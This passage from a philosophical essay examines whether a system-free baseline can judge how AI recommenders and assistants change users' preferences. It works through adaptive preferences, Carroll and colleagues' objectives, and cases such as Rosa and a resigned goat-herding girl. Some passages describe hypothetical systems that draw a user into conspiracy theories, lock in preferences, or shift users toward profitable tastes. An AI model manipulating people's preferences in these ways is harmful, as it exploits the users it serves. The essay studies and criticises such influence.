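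Removing the system altogether comes closest to a baseline without it. Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment before the 2018 US election in which randomly chosen people gave up Facebook. Those who gave it up followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being than people who kept it. But they still lived among friends and politicians who used Facebook, so the experiment shows what happens when one person leaves the platform, not what that person's preferences would have been if it had never existed.

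## Do adaptive preferences undermine the system-free baseline?

Adaptive preferences undermine the baseline as a standard of acceptable change, but not as a measure of how much a system has changed someone. Without the AI system, a person's poverty and her neighbours' opinions would still shape what she wants.

Rosa, who is sixteen, wants to be an engineer, but no firm in her town hires women. Without any AI system, her interest in engineering would fall from 8 out of 10 to 3 by age nineteen, and she would sincerely say that she preferred office work. An AI tutor that discussed bridges with her every week would keep her interest at 8. A video app that showed her whatever her friends were watching would let it fall to 3. Measured against the system-free baseline, the tutor would change her interest by five points and the app wouldn't change it at all.

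### The argument in steps

The argument against using the baseline as a standard runs as follows:

1. Some of the changes that people's preferences would go through without an AI system are adaptations to deprivation or injustice.
2. A preference that someone acquires in this way may not be her own, or may be bad for her.
3. A system can therefore keep someone close to the baseline while she acquires inauthentic or harmful preferences, so closeness doesn't show that a change is acceptable.
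4. A system can also move someone away from the baseline by preventing or undoing such an adaptation, so distance doesn't show that a change is wrong.
5. Distance from the baseline therefore can't be the standard for judging a system's influence.

The second step is the most disputed. Breakey would call Rosa sensible for no longer wanting a job that nobody will give her, and Bruckner would accept her new preference if she endorsed it on reflection. But the argument requires only some bad cases, and both philosophers admit there are some.

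The first step is easier to defend than it looks, because it matters little whether people once wanted more and gave it up. If girls in West Bengal had low ambitions only because they had never imagined a woman in office, a baseline without women leaders would have preserved their ignorance instead of their resignation, and closeness to that baseline would be no more reassuring. Mill, who thought that women's supposed nature was artificial, would hardly have accepted such a baseline as a standard either.

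Kanwal and Tran come closest to making this argument when they concede that a baseline of no intervention isn't enough where people's preferences already reflect harms such as discrimination. They add that a system may then have to intervene to preserve a person's agency. They also cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that unequal power shapes people's preferences about things like work, care and obedience. But they make the point briefly and don't explain how a system would recognize such cases.

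Carroll and colleagues concede less. They note that the natural course of someone's preferences may not be "perfect", and that a system tied to that course would not help her improve on it. They mention Elster's adaptive preferences only in a survey of earlier economics, and don't apply the idea to the inaction policy.

A baseline can still be useful. Doctors testing a drug compare patients who take it with patients who don't. The comparison helps to show what the drug does, but nobody defines health as the condition of the untreated patients. Similarly, we need the figure of 3 to know that the tutor made any difference to Rosa, even if we don't think 3 is where she ought to be.

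A defender of the standard could choose a better baseline, such as the course Rosa's interests would take in a town where firms hired women. Kanwal and Tran allow this, since they let the reference policy depend on the setting. The tutor might then be close to the baseline and the app far from it. But anyone who chooses this baseline has already judged that Rosa's town treats her unjustly and that its effect on her ambitions is bad. The objection to the app rests on that judgement rather than on the app's distance from the baseline.

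### The conspiracy case with new labels

Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, makes the problem more precise if we keep the numbers and change the story. Suppose the goat-herding girl is now fourteen and resigned to having no schooling. Her brother's phone has an AI assistant that knows of a boarding school with free places. At each turn, the assistant can show her what life at the school is like or do nothing. She would rate these actions as follows:

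| Her state of mind | The assistant does nothing | The assistant shows her the school |
|---|---|---|
| Resigned to no schooling | 10 | −100 |
| Has seen the alternative | −100 | 100 |

While she is resigned, talk of school upsets her. Once she has seen the school, she wants to hear more and thinks the assistant should show it to her even if she becomes resigned again. As in Bob's case, one turn of doing nothing returns her to her original state of mind. This is unrealistic, but it keeps the two examples identical.

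Over three turns without any action from the assistant, she stays resigned throughout. The three objectives that use the inaction policy then give these results:

- Natural shifts reward uses the ratings she would have given without the assistant. Doing nothing scores 3 × 10 = 30, while showing her the school every time scores 3 × (−100) = −300.
- Constrained real-time reward doesn't allow the assistant to alter the natural course of her preferences. Showing her the school would alter it, so the assistant does nothing.
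- ParetoUD requires every possible self to rate a policy at least as highly as doing nothing. The girl who has seen the school rates showing it at 300 and doing nothing at −300, but the resigned girl rates them at −300 and 30. Her objection is enough to rule it out.

All three recommend doing nothing, as they do for Bob. That seems right for him, but it means she never hears about a free place at a school.

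Changing the objective doesn't solve the problem. If the assistant instead adds up her ratings as she gives them, showing her the school at every turn scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. This is more than 30, so she learns about the school. But the same sum would lead a system to convert Bob. Any rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike.

Carroll and colleagues make this point with a milder example. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but does once she is energized. Her ratings match Bob's exactly, so if Bob should be left alone and Diana should be nudged, no single objective gives the right result in both cases. Carroll and colleagues find nudging Diana hard to assess, because she may have good reason not to want the trainer to bother her, and they judge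 doing nothing to be roughly acceptable. But the girl may lose her education, which is much more than Diana loses by staying on the couch for an afternoon.

The girl's adaptation also explains why the objectives fail her. Suppose she had only stopped asking her father about school and still wished to go. She might then rate doing nothing at −10 and seeing the school at 50, even before the assistant had shown her anything. An assistant following either natural shifts reward or ParetoUD would now show it to her. In a similar example from Carroll and colleagues, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Every possible Taylor thinks staying stuck is the worst outcome, so ParetoUD allows a system to encourage either career. These two objectives therefore permit help for people who are unhappy with their situation but not for people who have stopped minding it, which was also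 Sen's complaint about measures of satisfaction.

Baber might reply that the resigned girl has preferred school all along, and that her −100 reflects only the pain of hoping for it. The model can't represent this difference. Its ratings are whatever a preference-learning method would infer from a person at that moment, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods mix preferences with beliefs and emotions. If Baber is right, the girl's preference hasn't adapted, but an assistant that relies on her ratings will still say nothing.

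A richer model could distinguish the girl from Bob. Kanwal and Tran represent people's beliefs separately from their preferences, and propose that a system should not increase the factual errors that influence what people want. If the conspiracy theories are false, Bob's conversion would break this rule, while the girl learns something true. But Kanwal and Tran deliberately exclude moral disagreement from the rule. If the girl already knows about the school and believes girls should not attend, she may not be making a factual error.

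They also propose limiting how much conflict a system may create among a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. That limit could work against her, because someone who is fully resigned has little such conflict, and telling her about a school that her father won't let her attend may create a great deal.

### In defence of the baseline

A defender of the baseline can reply that we can measure an assistant's influence without approving of what would have happened otherwise. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) defines the value of a system as the difference it makes, compared with a credible baseline, to people's lasting capabilities to flourish. We use the baseline to measure what difference the assistant made to the girl, and her capabilities to judge whether it was an improvement. She gains a real opportunity when she learns of the free place,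 even if she turns it down.

Ruan also denies that satisfying a system-induced want amounts to flourishing, so the assistant couldn't earn credit just by making her love its videos. But somebody has to decide which capabilities count, and Ruan wants the people affected to take part. That brings back the problem of villagers who leave schooling off their own list.

The baseline can also restrain a system that profits from changing people. Carroll and colleagues point out that the difficulties they describe would arise even if designers cared only about users' welfare, whereas real companies face economic pressures that often conflict with it. Suppose the video app earns money for every minute Rosa watches, and she watches more once she has given up on engineering. A limit on how far the app may move her from the baseline would stop it from speeding up that change, without anyone having to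 decide whether engineering was good for her.

However, the same limit would also stop the tutor. Applying it only to systems whose owners gain from the change wouldn't solve this, because a tutoring company also earns more from a keen pupil. A more workable rule would let a company exceed the limit if it could justify the change to someone who doesn't share its profits. Kanwal and Tran suggest that requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows, which would at least spare a company from having to justify a timetable app.

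The most serious defence of the system-free baseline is that letting a system correct "deformed" wants invites abuse. One government might decide that religious girls want to dress modestly only because of their upbringing, and another that girls want to go to university only because of foreign films. Either could order the assistant to correct the want and dismiss a girl's protests as a symptom of it. Kavita's charity could influence the wives in one town, but an assistant could influence millions of people at once.

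Privileged reward, the one objective of Carroll and colleagues' eight that relies on preferences the designers consider correct, carries this danger. If the designers choose the preferences the girl has after seeing the school, the assistant will show it to her at every opportunity, even if she attends for a year and decides that she would rather keep goats. If they choose the preferences Bob has as a conspiracy theorist, the same objective will keep him a conspiracy theorist.

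A system that serves a person's initial preferences can trap him in a similar way. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, it will keep him one and push him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking him again every few months may not help, because he may repeat the preference that the system has maintained.

The danger of abuse is a good reason not to let a system decide which preferences to correct. It is a much weaker reason for not telling the girl about a free place at a school, since the assistant can mention the place without judging that anything is wrong with what she wants. Constrained real-time reward forbids both, because it forbids any effect on how her preferences develop. A better rule would let the assistant tell her about the place but forbid it to keep trying to persuade her until she wanted to go.

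### Users whom earlier systems have shaped

All these defences assume that we can say what a person's preferences would be without AI, but for many users we no longer can. Suppose a fifteen-year-old has watched recommended videos since she was four. If a new app's baseline starts today, it includes the tastes she got from earlier apps. If it starts when she was four, nobody can work out with any confidence what she would be like after eleven years without recommendations.

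A baseline that starts today can still be used to measure what the new app adds. But it gives companies a reason to influence users before anyone starts measuring, because the results will then count as part of the natural course. In the model, Bob loses his conspiracy theories after the system does nothing for one turn, but people drawn into such theories by a real platform may not recover when it stops.

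Other systems also keep running when one system does nothing. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a news recommender can show either clickbait or ordinary news. They count showing ordinary news as doing nothing because a site that ranked stories by users' votes would probably show it by default, though they admit this choice is somewhat arbitrary. The baseline in that example is therefore what another recommender would have shown.

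### Asking people how they want to change

If the baseline can't be the standard, we could instead ask people which kinds of change they accept. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish second-order preferences from preferences about how one's preferences form. A man might be happy to become a vegetarian if a friend persuaded him, but not if an app changed his diet by hiding every recipe with meat. Franklin and colleagues think people have strong reason to want influences that serve their interests, help them pursue their own goals and don't manipulate them.

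This approach can distinguish cases that look the same when judged by the baseline. Bob might object to a feed gradually drawing him into conspiracy theories, while the girl might not object to someone telling her plainly about a school. The approach can also give grounds for objecting to changes that happen without any AI system. Colburn's objection to covert influence, which Franklin and colleagues cite, also applies to the girl's resignation if she lost interest in school without noticing why.

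Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no direct way to express preferences about changes in a person's state of mind. The person can rate the assistant's actions, but she can't rate those changes separately. They suggest adding such ratings to show which influences are legitimate.

But preferences about change can be adaptive themselves. The girl may say that her father should decide what she hears about, or that nobody should put ideas in her head, because girls in her village learn to say so. We could instead ask what she would accept if she were well informed and had time to reflect. Franklin and colleagues point out that this raises the same question again, because the demand for information and calm reflection is itself a preference about preferences. Some people think their truest wants appear when they are emotional. The regress that affected tests of endorsement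 therefore returns. Even so, asking people how they want to change would still protect the many users who object to manipulation.

### Norms for the system's role

Another approach relies less on the user's preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that matching a person's preferences gives no clear guidance once those preferences change or conflict. They want each system to follow norms suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate those norms.

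This handles the relabelled example well, because a role adds information that isn't in the ratings. A teacher who never mentioned a free place at a school would be failing at her job, whereas a video service has no comparable duty to introduce Bob to conspiracy theories. We can therefore expect a system in the teacher's role to mention the school place and a video service not to introduce the theories, even if the ratings are the same in both cases. The norms can also govern how a system speaks, for instance by requiring a tutor to answer questions honestly and to drop a subject when a pupil asks.

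Adaptive preferences can return when people negotiate the norms. If the stakeholders are the adults of the girl's village, they may agree that a good tutor teaches girls to read labels and count goats and doesn't unsettle them with talk of boarding schools. The girls may agree too. It helps to include women who left the village and studied elsewhere, since they know both ways of life. But someone has to decide that these women are stakeholders, and the village elders may object.

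Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention contractualist methods, which look for principles that people could justify to one another. These methods rely less on what the villagers currently want. A norm that kept girls ignorant of free schooling would be hard to justify to a girl who later found out about the schooling. But the standard then depends on a view of what people owe each other, as Rawls's imaginary agreement does, and the villagers may reject that view.

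### An adviser that argues back

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, considers AI advisers that help people live by their own values. Such an adviser would keep one model of the user as she is and another of the person she hopes to become, and try to move her toward the second. A problem arises when a user rejects its advice. Suppose it reminds a vegetarian of his principles and he replies that he no longer holds them. The adviser may have misunderstood him, he may have changed his mind, or he may be making excuses because he wants to eat lamb. The adviser may ignore a real change if it holds him to his old values, or help him deceive himself if it accepts whatever he says.

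Lang's solution is for the adviser and the user to reason together. Each can ask the other for reasons, and the adviser points out where the user's words, hopes and behaviour conflict, without overruling him or simply agreeing. An abrupt, major change with little explanation would need more justification than a small one with a clear motive.

This could sometimes expose an adaptation. An adviser that had known Rosa since she was sixteen could remind her at nineteen that she used to design bridges, and ask whether she had lost interest in engineering or only in looking for a job. An assistant that followed her current preferences would not ask this. If she had merely given up hope, the question might be enough to make her notice.

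The goat-herding girl would benefit less, because she may have no earlier ambition for the adviser to recall. Lang also gives default support to the outlook that the user endorses on reflection, which in her case is that girls stay with the goats. Scrutinizing abrupt changes more closely than gradual ones also favours slow adaptation over sudden discovery. A girl who loses interest in school over six years may never make a change large enough to need explaining, whereas a girl who wants to enrol the day after visiting a school will have to explain the change, even though the visit gives her a good reason for it.

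Lang allows that a weaker outlook may be the start of a new ambition, and mentions Huckleberry Finn, who helps the enslaved man Jim escape while believing that he is doing wrong. Huck's considered view came from a slave-owning society, and his sympathy was the better guide. An adviser that applied this lesson would take the girl's curiosity about school seriously even if she apologized for it. But it would need some reason to trust her curiosity over her principles, and her own values may not provide one. Lang also assumes that people choose to use the adviser, and someone who has stopped hoping for a different life may see no use for it.

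### A theory of which preferences matter

In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that recommender research needs better foundations. Researchers commonly justify recommenders by saying that these systems estimate what users prefer and then provide it, which assumes the preference-satisfaction view of welfare. Khosrowi and Beck object that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and relies on outdated economics instead. They sketch a research programme to work out which preferences bear on a person's welfare.

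With such a theory, which the baseline lacks, a designer could estimate how Rosa's preferences would develop with and without the tutor, and then ask in which case her life would go better. Under the theory, a company also couldn't treat a click as proof that the user benefited. If Rosa watches videos about office work because she has given up on engineering, the company would have to explain why satisfying that interest makes her better off.

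But the theory would need a rule for adaptive preferences, and the existing proposals conflict. If it counted every preference people would keep if fully informed, it would include Helen's wish to put her husband first. If it excluded preferences shaped by injustice, it might discount Ilse's love of teaching, which seems only to benefit her. If it relied on a list of what people need, someone would have to justify the list to those who don't want what is on it. Two coherent theories could imply different answers about whether the assistant should show the girl the school.
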